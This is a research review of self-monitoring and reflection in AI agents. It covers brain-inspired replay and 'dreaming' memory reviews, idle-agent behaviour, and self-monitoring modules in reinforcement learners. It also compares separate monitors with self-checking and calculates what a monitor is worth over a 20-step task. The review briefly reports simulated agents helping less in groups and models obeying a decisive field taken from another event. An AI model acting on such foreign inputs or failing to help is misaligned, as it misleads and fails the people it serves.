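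This only works if the memory contains a success. An agent that had never created the folder would have to imagine doing so, and Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus produces such "pseudo-experience" by recombining pieces of memory. Small variations on those memories let an agent prepare for situations it will rarely or never meet, which the researchers give as one reason why human memory is noisy and people daydream. But an agent that misunderstands the world may imagine rewards it would not get. If it wrongly imagines that a second attempt at the same command will succeed, replay will strengthen the mistake.

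Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that learning without outside input can introduce bias. They suggest replaying the most informative experiences more often and giving new ones priority. This changes which experiences the agent learns from but does not correct a false imagined reward. Kawato and Cortese, who also assign simulated learning to the DMN, expect the brain to learn faster from real trials than from simulated ones, which would limit the damage from a bad simulation.

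Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the DMN does some monitoring. In their account, its posterior midline region tracks the outcomes of possible actions, while the right temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain, signals prediction errors and turns attention outwards when something unexpected happens. They also suggest that the ventromedial PFC estimates value and the dorsomedial PFC weighs up actions.

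The evidence for this division of labour is indirect. Using the sizes of DMN regions in brain scans of 9,932 people, Dohmatob and colleagues could predict 11% of the variation in the size of the left nucleus accumbens, a reward region, and 14% in the right. They call this evidence tentative, and it has little bearing on replay. They also cite a more relevant experiment, in which triggering a mouse's memory of a place during sleep changed where the mouse chose to go when awake. This supports a role for the hippocampus, and they propose disrupting other DMN regions to see whether those are necessary too. *Key role of the default mode network in transfer of motor learning* (Imamizu and Kondo, 2025) discusses a newer study that links the DMN to applying movement skills in new situations. The finding fits the idea that the network reuses past experience, but the study does not test whether it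 does so by reinforcement learning.

Dohmatob and colleagues interpreted the brain using replay, which was already part of deep Q-learning, the method behind well-known game-playing programs. They do not claim that the DMN is identical to a reinforcement-learning algorithm. An engineer who takes replay from their account is therefore adopting an idea already used in machine learning.

### An agent with a default mode

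Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, built a DMN module for simulated people. Their agent, PSYA, uses the LLM Llama-3-70B and has an executive mode and a DMN mode, with a switch modelled on the salience network. The executive mode plans the day, reflects on memories and chooses the next action. The DMN mode has three functions:

- Scenario simulation replays a memorable event with different behaviour, or rehearses a planned one.
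- Self and social cognition examines the agent's own personality and infers what others are thinking.
- Mind-wandering follows loose associations.

Dong and colleagues describe the switch in words, not with a formula. It selects the DMN mode when the agent is relaxed, for example on a walk, and the executive mode when the agent is planning or working. Random disturbances can also put the agent into DMN mode during a task, to make it more lifelike. In DMN mode, the agent can take the three functions in turn, pick the one most similar to its current memories, or pick the one most relevant to its goal. Dong and colleagues call this choice stochastic, but none of the three rules as written is random.

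Eight agents went through a day in a small town. Versions of the system were then compared in three scenes: a job interview, a confession and a coffee tasting. Three people scored the behaviour from 0 to 5.

| Version | Natural emotion | Consistent personality | Varied behaviour | Credible behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without emotion model or DMN mode | 3.65 | 3.46 | 2.73 | 4.21 |
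| With emotion model only | 4.36 | 3.67 | 2.88 | 4.37 |
| With scenario simulation only | 3.82 | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.42 |
| With self and social cognition only | 3.70 | 4.83 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| With mind-wandering only | 3.78 | 3.50 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Complete | 4.41 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.57 |

Each function mainly improved the quality it was designed for. After the failed interview, most versions went for a walk or talked to a friend, while the one with mind-wandering recalled a book about animal protection and visited an animal shelter. But Dong and colleagues did not include a control in which they simply told the LLM to vary its behaviour or stay in character. They also drew the raters from their own laboratory and picked the three who agreed with one another most, so the reported agreement (above 0.7) is probably too high.

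Dong and colleagues also repeated classic psychology experiments with agents in place of people. In one of the original experiments, people were asked to let a team into their home for two hours. Of those who had earlier answered a few questions about household products, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had no earlier contact. The baseline agents almost always refused. The complete agents agreed in 55.6% of cases after answering the questions, close to the human rate, but in only 5.6% without earlier contact, so the earlier contact had a larger effect on them than on people.

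In these experiments, agents succeed by behaving like people, even when people behave badly. One simulated emergency involves someone having an epileptic seizure, a situation in which people are known to be less likely to take responsibility when others are present. The baseline agents took responsibility nearly every time. Agents with scenario simulation did so 100% of the time in groups of two, 62% in groups of three and 38% in groups of six. Dong and colleagues rightly count this as a better simulation of people, but a user would want an assistant that behaves like the baseline.

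Another experiment concerned how people change their opinions to fit what they have said. At first, none of the versions reproduced the human results. Dong and colleagues then gave the agents a way to relieve the conflict and a rule that an activity is worth doing only if it is meaningful or suitably paid. The results for versions with self and social cognition moved closer to the human ones, so the improvement was partly due to the added instructions.

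Scenario simulation comes closest to monitoring, since it can replay a past event to explore what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. None of these experiments measured whether this stopped an agent from repeating a mistake. PSYA's regular review of memories is part of its executive mode, so even in this design most of the review of past events happens outside the DMN.

### Daydreaming for new ideas

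Mind-wandering makes PSYA's characters more varied, and the writer Gwern proposes using a similar process to make discoveries. His essay *LLM Daydreaming* starts from the puzzle of why LLMs, with all their knowledge, had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough. One possible reason is that an LLM works only when someone gives it a prompt, whereas people's minds keep making connections in the background. Gwern suggests a loop, loosely inspired by the DMN, that runs while the system is otherwise idle:

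1. The system draws two stored ideas at random.
2. An LLM looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question.
3. A second prompt makes an LLM act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system stores the ideas that score well, so that later rounds can combine them with others.

A store of 1,000 ideas has 499,500 possible pairs, and each new idea adds at least 1,000 more, so the loop does not easily run out of combinations. It relies on the assumption that good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce.

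However, when good ideas are rare, the critic has to be very strict. Suppose one pair in 1,000 leads to something valuable, and the critic accepts 90% of the good ideas and only 2% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, it accepts about one good idea and 20 bad ones, so over 95% of what enters the store is worthless, and later rounds draw on it. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and raises the possibility of an outside judge reviewing ideas before the system saves them.

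The process would also be expensive. From the human example, Gwern roughly estimates an upper bound of 20 to 1 for the cost of daydreaming, and expects few users to pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. He also writes that a good solution might cost about 100 times as much per task, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 1 bound. The essay reports no experiment, so the rate of useful ideas and the cost of finding one are unknown.

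The critic evaluates only new ideas, not the agent's past behaviour, so the loop does no self-monitoring. Its random sampling might retrieve a failed command and a useful fact about folders, but no step checks whether the agent has been repeating itself.

### A dream mode on a timer

*Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) describes a scheduler that decides when an agent should reflect. A regular signal, the "heartbeat", prompts the scheduler to check the agent's condition and surroundings and choose an activity, such as doing a task, recalling an event or analysing a failure. If no task is waiting, the scheduler can choose dream mode, which cuts the agent off from outside input. An urgent event ends dream mode immediately.

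In dream mode, the agent would summarise its logs and discard what it no longer needs, simulate past events with different choices, and set itself goals based on gaps in its knowledge. The simulations would amount to monitoring if the agent compared their outcomes with what actually happened. To help agents stuck in a loop, Su also includes recent actions in the scheduler's input, so that the input changes even when the surroundings do not. The scheduler could then learn to avoid repetition, but this isn't guaranteed, because a network can also learn to repeat recent actions.

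Su trained a small neural network to predict hourly activities over 1,800 days of artificial data, but did not test dream mode or any LLM agent. The six activities included "recall the past" and "imagine the future", but these were only labels, and no system carried them out.

On 270 test days, the network predicted each of the six activities at least some of the time and identified 78.3% of the hours with the two rarest ones. The entropy of its predictions was 2.31 bits, compared with 2.35 in the data. Comparing entropies is a weak test of scheduling, because randomly shuffling the predictions across the day would not change their entropy.

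Su then added a seventh activity to the rules that generated the data and retrained the network. In the one day shown, the network placed the new activity at 16:00, although the rules allowed it only around midday. Su describes the system as integrating new thinking modules autonomously, but in this experiment Su changed the data and retrained the network.

### Reviewing memory and preparing answers

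*Generative Agents* (2023) had a working reflection module before any of these systems. It placed 25 LLM characters in a small town, where they regularly drew broader conclusions from their memories and stored them for later use. PSYA's baseline is a version of this design. On TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, the complete version of *Generative Agents* scored 29.89 for believability, the version without reflection 26.88, and the version without reflection or planning 25.64. Human crowdworkers writing in the characters' place scored 22.95.

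Reflection helped most when a decision required combining many experiences. But the characters sometimes failed to retrieve the right memory or embellished what they knew, so their answers could be believable but false. In this design, characters review the past, including their own conduct, mainly to form conclusions rather than to find errors.

A stored error can carry over into later reflections, as it can in the running summaries that Kaiya and colleagues gave their characters. If each update has a 5% chance of adding a false statement and nothing removes it, a memory has about a 36% chance of containing no false statements after 20 updates.

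*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and Gonzalez, 2025) describes a model that uses idle time to prepare for questions. It receives the background material before anyone asks about it, anticipates likely questions and works out useful results. On two sets of mathematics problems adapted for this purpose, the prepared model reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the usual computation at the time of the question. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other.

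The fivefold saving excludes the tokens used for preparation, so preparation reduces the total only if enough questions share it. Suppose an answer normally takes 5,000 tokens, preparation takes 10,000, and each prepared answer takes 1,000. A single question then takes 11,000 tokens, more than twice the usual amount, but ten questions average 2,000 each. When Lin and colleagues tested several related questions about the same material, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5.

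Lin and colleagues' system has the clearest measured gain for the computation it uses of the systems discussed here. It is also the furthest from monitoring, because the model studies material for future questions and does not judge its past actions. Lin and colleagues found that this preparation helps most when the questions are predictable, which is discouraging for Gwern's loop, since that loop is meant to find connections nobody would think to ask about.

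### Dreaming between sessions

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a research preview of "dreaming", a memory review that runs between an agent's working sessions. Horne's *Claude’s latest AI trick sounds weirdly human* (2026) reports that it looks for recurring mistakes and for ways of working that agents tend to settle on, and tidies up their notes. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* adds that it can find patterns across several agents, and that developers decide how often it runs and whether to check its changes before applying them. Unlike the daydreaming loop, this review examines what agents have done, so it counts as monitoring. It also exerts some control, since the revised notes influence later sessions.

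Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) sets out the reasoning for having an agent review its notes after a task. An agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next, so notes it makes during a task can be wrong or soon out of date. Anthropic compares the later review to the way the hippocampus replays experiences during rest and passes some of them to the cortex for long-term storage. The analogy is with memory consolidation, not with the DMN as a whole. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article by 机器之心, explains that the model's weights don't change and the lessons are stored as notes outside the model.

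Another Chinese report, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), describes a case in which the review got Claude out of a loop. While playing *Pokémon Red*, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, relied on the note and kept falling into the same traps. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original game logs and corrected the mistake, and it later got through that part of the game.

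The original logs made the correction possible. The agent's own summaries gave the wrong location, and a model reviewing only those summaries would have had no evidence that it was wrong. Keeping the raw logs therefore helps stop errors from building up from one reflection to the next, but only if the reviewing model checks the relevant part. This single case does not establish how often dreaming finds such errors or introduces new ones.

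杨 also compares the notes different Claude models took in the game. Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, many of which soon became useless, and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 kept only nine files, mostly plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is newer and may simply play better, so the comparison doesn't show how much its notes helped. Telling a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory, which suggests that a reflection module should not be just a list of mistakes.

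Dreaming also selects important notes to load at the start of each new session. 杨 reports that loading too many notes uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions.

### What agents do without a task

These systems give the agent something specific to do when it is idle. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what happens without such instructions, running six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each cycle ended with a note that became the input to the next, and the agent could also save memories and send messages to a human operator. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

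Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent spent its free time thinking mainly about itself. Opus 4.1 did so in every run. In one, it moved from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness, and later concluded that its exchange with the operator had meaning because its length was limited. An idle module that produced this kind of text would use computation without checking any work, though much of the text would sound self-aware.

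Some runs did include real checks. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its stored description of itself instead. It recorded the prediction as wrong, a simple form of self-monitoring. Its next prediction was much broader and named only a category of action, which made it more likely to be correct but did not necessarily improve the agent's self-model. One of the o3 agents designed a search algorithm, wrote code it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. Opus 4.1 dropped a weak argument about Gödel's theorems, but only after the operator questioned it.

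The system also had a simple monitor that checked for repetition by comparing the meaning of the agent's reflections. It issued a warning when their similarity passed 70% and a stronger one above 80%, but the agent could ignore both. Warnings were rare in runs of ten cycles, so the agents tended to return to the same subject without repeating themselves closely. Longer runs might be more repetitive, but Szeider did not test them.

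The prompt pushed the agents towards some of the behaviour that Szeider calls spontaneous. In it, Szeider described them as made for "continuous exploration", told them that they existed in cycles, and asked them to write private notes to themselves. The settings also limited random variation in the models' output, which makes it less surprising that some models behaved the same way in all three runs. With a different prompt, the agents might have spent more time on projects and less on philosophy.

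Szeider then asked each model to rate all 18 histories, presented as its own, on a ten-point scale from no inner experience to full human-like consciousness. Ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9, and agreement between models was low (a correlation of 0.23). On average, GPT-5 gave the histories produced by Sonnet 4 a score of 3.7, while Grok 4 gave them 9.3. Szeider does not claim that any of the models is conscious and attributes the behaviour to patterns in their training data. The disagreement gives engineers a reason to have an idle agent review its past actions rather than report on its own nature, because they can check its account of those actions against logs.

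## Self-monitoring trained into an agent's own network

A monitor can also be part of the neural network that chooses the agent's actions, so that the two learn together. This gives the monitor direct access to the network's internal state, but the agent may not learn to use the monitor's output. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested such monitors in small reinforcement-learning agents against several kinds of control.

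### A predator-prey world and three monitoring modules

Xie's agent moves on a ring 100 units long with five pieces of food and two predators. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays still. Eating a piece of food earns 1 point. If a predator catches the agent, it loses 5 points and reappears at a random place. The predators move at about 60% of the agent's speed. A danger zone also sweeps around the ring from time to time, and the agent loses points while it is inside.

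The network has three levels of 32 units each, which change at different speeds. At each step, a level mixes its old state, h, with a newly calculated one, x:

new h = (1 − α)h + αx, where α = Δt / (τ + Δt)

Δt is the time since the last step. Each level has a time constant, τ, which starts at 5 for the fast level, 30 for the medium one and 100 for the slow one, and training can adjust it. With these starting values and a Δt of 1, new information makes up about 17% of the fast level's next state, 3% of the medium level's and 1% of the slow level's. The fast level can therefore track a nearby predator while the slow level tracks longer patterns. Every ten steps, a shared workspace passes information between the levels.

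Xie added three monitoring modules:

- The metacognition module produces a confidence value between 0 and 1. It also predicts each level's next state, and the average squared error of these predictions is the agent's "surprise".
- The temporal self-model predicts the states of all three levels five steps ahead and scores how predictable each level is.
- The subjective duration module produces a "felt duration", d, which is meant to be higher when a lot is happening. It changes the discount factor, γ, the weight on later rewards.

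The formula for the discount factor is

γ = 0.99^(1 + 0.1(d − 1))

so a high felt duration makes the agent give slightly more weight to immediate rewards.

### Signals that the agent ignored

In the first version, the modules were add-ons whose outputs went back into the network as extra inputs, which the agent could use or ignore. Xie trained the predictions of the agent's own states with auxiliary losses, which are training targets besides the reward.

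The add-ons did not help. Xie measured performance as pieces of food eaten per death over the whole of training, using 20 runs with different random seeds. After 10,000 steps, agents with the add-ons averaged 0.75 and agents without monitoring averaged 0.74. A larger network without the add-ons averaged 0.86, and a version whose add-ons learned random targets averaged 0.85. None of the differences was statistically significant.

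The modules' outputs hardly changed during a run. In the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the standard deviation did not exceed 0.0051 in any run. Surprise levelled off within about 200 steps and did not change when the agent died.

Felt duration varied more, from 0.73 to 0.91, but this changed the discount factor only from 0.99027 to 0.99009. Under the formula used, even a felt duration of 2 would lower the discount factor only to 0.989, so this module could have had little effect whatever it learned.

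To test directly whether confidence influenced the agent, Xie changed it by 0.5, half its possible range, and compared the probabilities of the actions before (P) and after (Q). The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over the possible actions, a. The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they become more different. Suppose the agent moves left, stays or moves right with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the change in confidence shifted these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.025. Xie found an average below 0.00001, which in this example would be a shift of less than about 0.2 percentage points from left to stay.

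This test may miss slower effects because Xie recalculated only the policy head, the last part of the network, which turns its state into action probabilities. In the add-on version, confidence enters with the other inputs and has to pass through the three levels before it reaches the policy head, but a signal that barely varies can carry little information by any route.

Xie's explanation is that the signals were redundant. The modules calculated them from the network's internal state, which came from the agent's observations, so they contained nothing that the agent could not already work out. Another possible reason is that no term in the training loss compares the confidence output with the agent's performance, so nothing trained that output to behave like confidence. A useful confidence signal would probably have to be trained on the outcomes of the agent's choices.

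### Putting the signals on the decision path

Xie then built an integrated version, in which the agent could not bypass the signals so easily. Each signal had a fixed job:

- Confidence, c, controls exploration during training. A bonus for varied actions has a weight of 0.01 × (1.5 − c), so it is 0.014 when confidence is 0.1 and 0.006 when it is 0.9.
- Surprise triggers the shared workspace when it passes a learned threshold, replacing the fixed schedule of every ten steps.
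- The self-model's forecast for the slow level goes straight into the policy head. The policy head also receives a mixture of the three levels' current states, in which the more predictable levels count for more.

The main comparison used a non-stationary world, whose conditions change over time. The predators alternate between fast and slow phases, and the agent's observations are noisy and incomplete. All the food looks the same, but 30% of it is poisonous, and the agent loses 2 points for eating it. The table shows the results after 50,000 steps, again with 20 seeds per version.

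| Version | Food per death | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on monitoring | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Add-on modules trained on random targets | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| Integrated monitoring | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Larger network without monitoring | 1.18 | 0.40 |

The integrated version did better than the add-on version in 13 of the 20 paired runs. The effect was medium to large (d = 0.62) but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The integrated version did not reliably beat the agent with no monitor (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). The larger network, which had about as many parameters as the integrated version, had the highest average, but its lead over the integrated version was not significant (p = 0.40).

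Monitoring may still help. The 95% confidence interval for the integrated version's advantage over no monitoring, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.16 to +0.26. The case for integration over add-ons is also uncertain, because its strongest result relative to variability came from the non-stationary world at 50,000 steps. In the same world after 10,000 steps, the integrated version averaged 0.84 and the add-on version 0.87.

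Xie also tested each route separately. The agent averaged 1.04 with only the self-model's route connected, 0.96 with only confidence and 0.94 with only surprise. Xie concludes that the self-model contributed most, but these differences are small, and 1.04 is almost the same as the score with no monitoring.

Connecting the self-model to the policy head also made the head bigger. Xie writes that integration added no learnable parameters except the surprise threshold, but doubling the head's input from 32 to 64 values adds 1,024 weights. This matches the reported increase from about 37,400 parameters to about 38,400. The gain over the add-on version could therefore come from the extra capacity.

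A random-feature control, which Xie notes is missing, would help settle this. It would give the policy head the same number of extra inputs but fill them with random numbers instead of the self-model's forecast. The forecast's content could explain the gain only if the agent did worse with the random numbers. Even then, integrated monitoring would still have to outperform the larger network to be worth adding.

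The add-ons may have done harm in a two-dimensional version of the world, where agents with them averaged 0.041 pieces of food per death, compared with 0.057 for agents without monitoring. Xie reports only that the add-ons failed to help, but the difference would be statistically significant (t of about 3), given the reported standard deviations and 20 seeds per version. The auxiliary losses may have caused it by pushing the shared network towards predicting itself rather than choosing good actions. However, all the agents did very badly in this world, and Xie did not test the integrated version there.

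### Agents that model their own attention

If Xie's signals were useless because they were redundant, self-monitoring should help more when it gives the agent information it cannot easily get otherwise. Research on attention schemas offers a test of this idea. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues proposed that the brain controls its attention partly by building a simplified model of it, called an attention schema, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement.

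Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, gave an attention schema to an agent that plays catch. A ball falls through a 10-by-10-pixel grid in ten steps, turning at an unpredictable point, and the agent has to move a paddle beneath it. Random noise covers the grid except inside a 3-by-3-pixel "spotlight" that the agent can move. A second grid, the schema, shows the spotlight's position but contains no information about the ball.

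On each of the ten steps, the agent gains 0.5 points if the ball is in the spotlight and loses 0.5 if it is not, so the maximum score is 5. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents on 150,000 games each. With the schema, the tracking score approached 3.5, which means the ball was in the spotlight on about 8.5 steps. Agents that never had the schema reached about 0.4, or 5.4 steps. Switching the schema off after training also lowered the score sharply.

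The effect is large, but the agents did not learn the schema. They were given an exact display of the spotlight's position, which they would otherwise have had to infer by finding the noise-free patch in the main grid. Wilterson and Graziano point out that the grid already contained this information, and acknowledge that a larger network or longer training might have made the schema unnecessary. The experiment shows that an agent learns faster when it can directly read an important part of its own state, a benefit engineers would expect from any good sensor.

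In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could learn a schema on its own. They replaced the automatic display with a black square that the agent could move independently of the spotlight.

| Condition | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
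| Automatic display of the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent did as well with its own square as with the automatic display. The square did not follow the spotlight exactly, but it still helped to show where the spotlight was. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to find the spotlight among 64 possible positions, and it was right 60% of the time from the noisy image alone and 81% when it also had the square.

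The benefit depended on the noise level. Moving the square at random did the most damage when each pixel outside the spotlight had a 50% chance of being black, and less at lower or higher chances. When every pixel outside is black, the spotlight stands out, so the agent can find it without help. This fits Xie's explanation that agents ignore signals that repeat what they already know, although Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent for each noise level.

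The square may also have served as a memory. Piefke and colleagues removed the 2021 agent's store of earlier screens, so the square was one of the few ways left to carry information from one step to the next. A trained agent nearly always kept the ball in its spotlight, so a square that recorded the ball's position would also have indicated where the spotlight was. The experiment therefore cannot fully establish whether the square modelled the agent's attention or just recorded the ball's position.

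In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) used agents that learn both their attention and a model of it. They compared five ways of connecting the two in games where agents cooperate to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. In the version closest to attention schema theory, a recurrent network, which retains information over time, predicts the attention mechanism's output and creates a mask that switches off parts of the attention. This version scored best over ten random seeds, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

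They then tested variants of this design, and two did best, one in which the mask acted directly on attention and one in which the predicted attention went into the policy. A variant that learned to predict attention but had no mask was not among the best. It resembles Xie's add-on version, because its predictions had no direct influence on behaviour. These comparisons support Xie's advice to put monitoring on the decision path, but they are as exploratory as the main result.

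An attention schema may be more useful to an agent's partners than to the agent itself. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify images and recorded their attention during the task. A second network then had to distinguish real recordings from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

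| Network that produced the attention | Receiver with schema (% correct) | Receiver without schema (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| With schema | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Without schema | 54.6 | 52.8 |

A receiver with a schema judged other networks somewhat better, but whether the observed network had one mattered much more. In both cases the schema made no significant difference to how well networks classified images or learned a second set of images. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain did not come simply from a more complex network.

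One proposed explanation is that a network trained to predict itself becomes simpler and more regular, and so easier for others to predict. But the networks with a schema also had a mask that set some attention values to zero, which could itself make a real pattern easier to distinguish from a scrambled one. The experiment did not include a network with the mask but no training in self-prediction, which would have separated the two explanations.

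In another test, two agents coloured the same picture and lost reward when they chose the same pixels at the same time. Pairs in which both agents had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04 per picture, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In mixed pairs, the agent without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, while its partner continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues infer that having a schema made an agent more predictable. A more predictable agent might be easier for a monitor outside its network to follow, but the researchers tested only partners that learned alongside the agent.

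In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) put a related module inside a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. The module compresses the network's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from those codes, and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. They report better accuracy and faster learning in classifying images and text. Because the module changes the attention that the network uses, its output affects the network's decisions. But these networks classify inputs and do not act, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent can monitor its own progress.

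### Whether a language model acts on its internal state

Xie's test of confidence has counterparts in research on LLMs. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) measures whether an agent's action changes when the information that should determine it changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. In the main test, the model chooses one of six actions, such as picking option A, deferring, or vetoing the action. The prompt includes a "decisive state", such as a reason, memory or constraint, and the researcher fixes the correct action in advance.

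Jia removed or scrambled the decisive state and left the rest of the prompt in place. In the strictest version of the test, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-32B fell from 99.8% to 3.7% without the decisive state. Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max, always chose correctly when the prompt contained only the decisive field. That field included the code for the correct action, so this part of the test is close to asking the model to follow an instruction.

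Jia and Xie both test whether changing a state changes the action, but they address different questions because Jia's state is text that the experimenter puts in the prompt, while Xie's is a signal that the network produces about itself. Jia states that "causal" refers to these changes to the prompt, not to a mechanism inside the model.

One of Jia's secondary measures is closer to self-monitoring. The agents also reported their reasons, memories and vetoes and described their own state, and Jia scored each kind of report from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the final action. Vetoes scored nearly 1.0, reasons and memories about 0.5, and self-descriptions about 0.003. Jia warns against reading too much into the self-description score, because the agents did well on a separate behavioural test of whether they stayed consistent with their earlier state.

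A model can also act on a state without checking it. When Jia inserted the decisive field from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event, and deferred if not, cut both rates to 3.3%.

The binding score may still be useful in practice. Jia tested six models on 300 real software bug reports, asking them to identify the file that needed changing. Adding the score to other predictors of success, such as the model's confidence, raised the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.935. Jia did not test whether the models could fix the bugs.

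Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, come closer to Xie's question because they changed activations inside a model. They first gave LLMs 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence from the probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to decline. The models declined more often when their earlier confidence was low, and confidence predicted declining far better than the other factors tested, such as the question's difficulty or topic.

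For the causal test, they used Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, did the same for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on other questions should make the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Gemma declined fewer questions when they added the difference and more when they subtracted it. In Xie's add-on agent, by contrast, a large change in confidence barely changed the action probabilities.

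The added pattern may partly encode a readiness to answer as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by how strongly Gemma preferred its best answer to declining. They used a statistical analysis to separate changes in confidence from changes in the rule for declining, and attributed the effect mainly to confidence. But in that analysis they counted the probability of declining as a form of confidence, and that probability is very close to the behaviour the analysis is supposed to explain. The earlier correlation avoids this problem because they measured confidence before declining was an option, but a correlation alone cannot show that confidence caused the choice.

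## Whether a separate monitor does better than self-checking

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that an LLM can hold information about its likely errors and act on it. If so, a model might be able to check its own work without a separate monitor. A separate monitor could still help, because a model may overlook a mistake it has just written even if it would notice the same mistake in someone else's text.

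### Degrees of separation

A check can be more or less separate from the work it examines. The table shows five arrangements, using the example of the agent that keeps repeating a failed installation command.

| Where the check happens | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Same response | The model rereads its command before it finishes writing | Nothing |
| New prompt, same conversation | The program asks the model whether the command was right | The pull to continue an unfinished text |
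| Fresh context | A new call to the same model contains only the goal, the command and the error | The earlier conversation and its assumptions |
| Different model | A model from another developer receives the same material | Blind spots that only the first model has |
| Outside test | A program looks for the missing folder | Reliance on an LLM's judgement |

An LLM generates each token to fit the text before it, so after making a mistake it tends to write more text that agrees with the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites research in which LLMs often did this after making a false statement. A new prompt interrupts this, but the mistake and the reasoning behind it stay in the model's input. A fresh context removes them, but it also removes any useful information the agent has gathered. A checker might then reject a correct command because its context doesn't include the user's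 request for an unusual folder.

Using a different model as the monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. In one task of the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Cacioli included six deliberately misleading questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that it was right. The models came from six families of developers, so on these questions even a monitor from another company would probably have approved the error. This shows that many models can get the same questions wrong and fail to detect their errors, although questions designed to mislead are not typical of an agent's work.

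An outside test avoids this problem but covers only what someone thought to test. For example, finding the folder does not show that the software works. The Monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) had only a fresh context, not a different model or an outside test.

### What a monitor is worth over 20 steps

Small differences in detection can matter a great deal over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and has to get 20 steps right in a row, on its own it finishes about 12% of its runs (0.9^20).

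Now add a monitor that flags 80% of the wrong steps and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. The agent redoes each flagged step once, with the same 90% chance of success, and the monitor does not check the second attempt. The chance that a step ends up right is the sum of three parts:

- The step is right and the monitor accepts it: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.
- The step is right, the monitor flags it anyway, and the retry is right too: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405.
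- The step is wrong, the monitor flags it, and the retry is right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072.

The total is 0.9675, and 0.9675^20 is about 0.52, so the agent now finishes 52% of its runs. If p is the chance of getting a step right, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the sum simplifies to

chance of a right step = p + p(1 − p)(D − F)

The gain therefore depends on the difference between D and F. A monitor that flags right and wrong steps at the same rate provides no gain, no matter how many errors it catches.

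| Situation | D | F | Right steps | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 90% | 12% |
| Good monitor | 80% | 5% | 96.75% | 52% |
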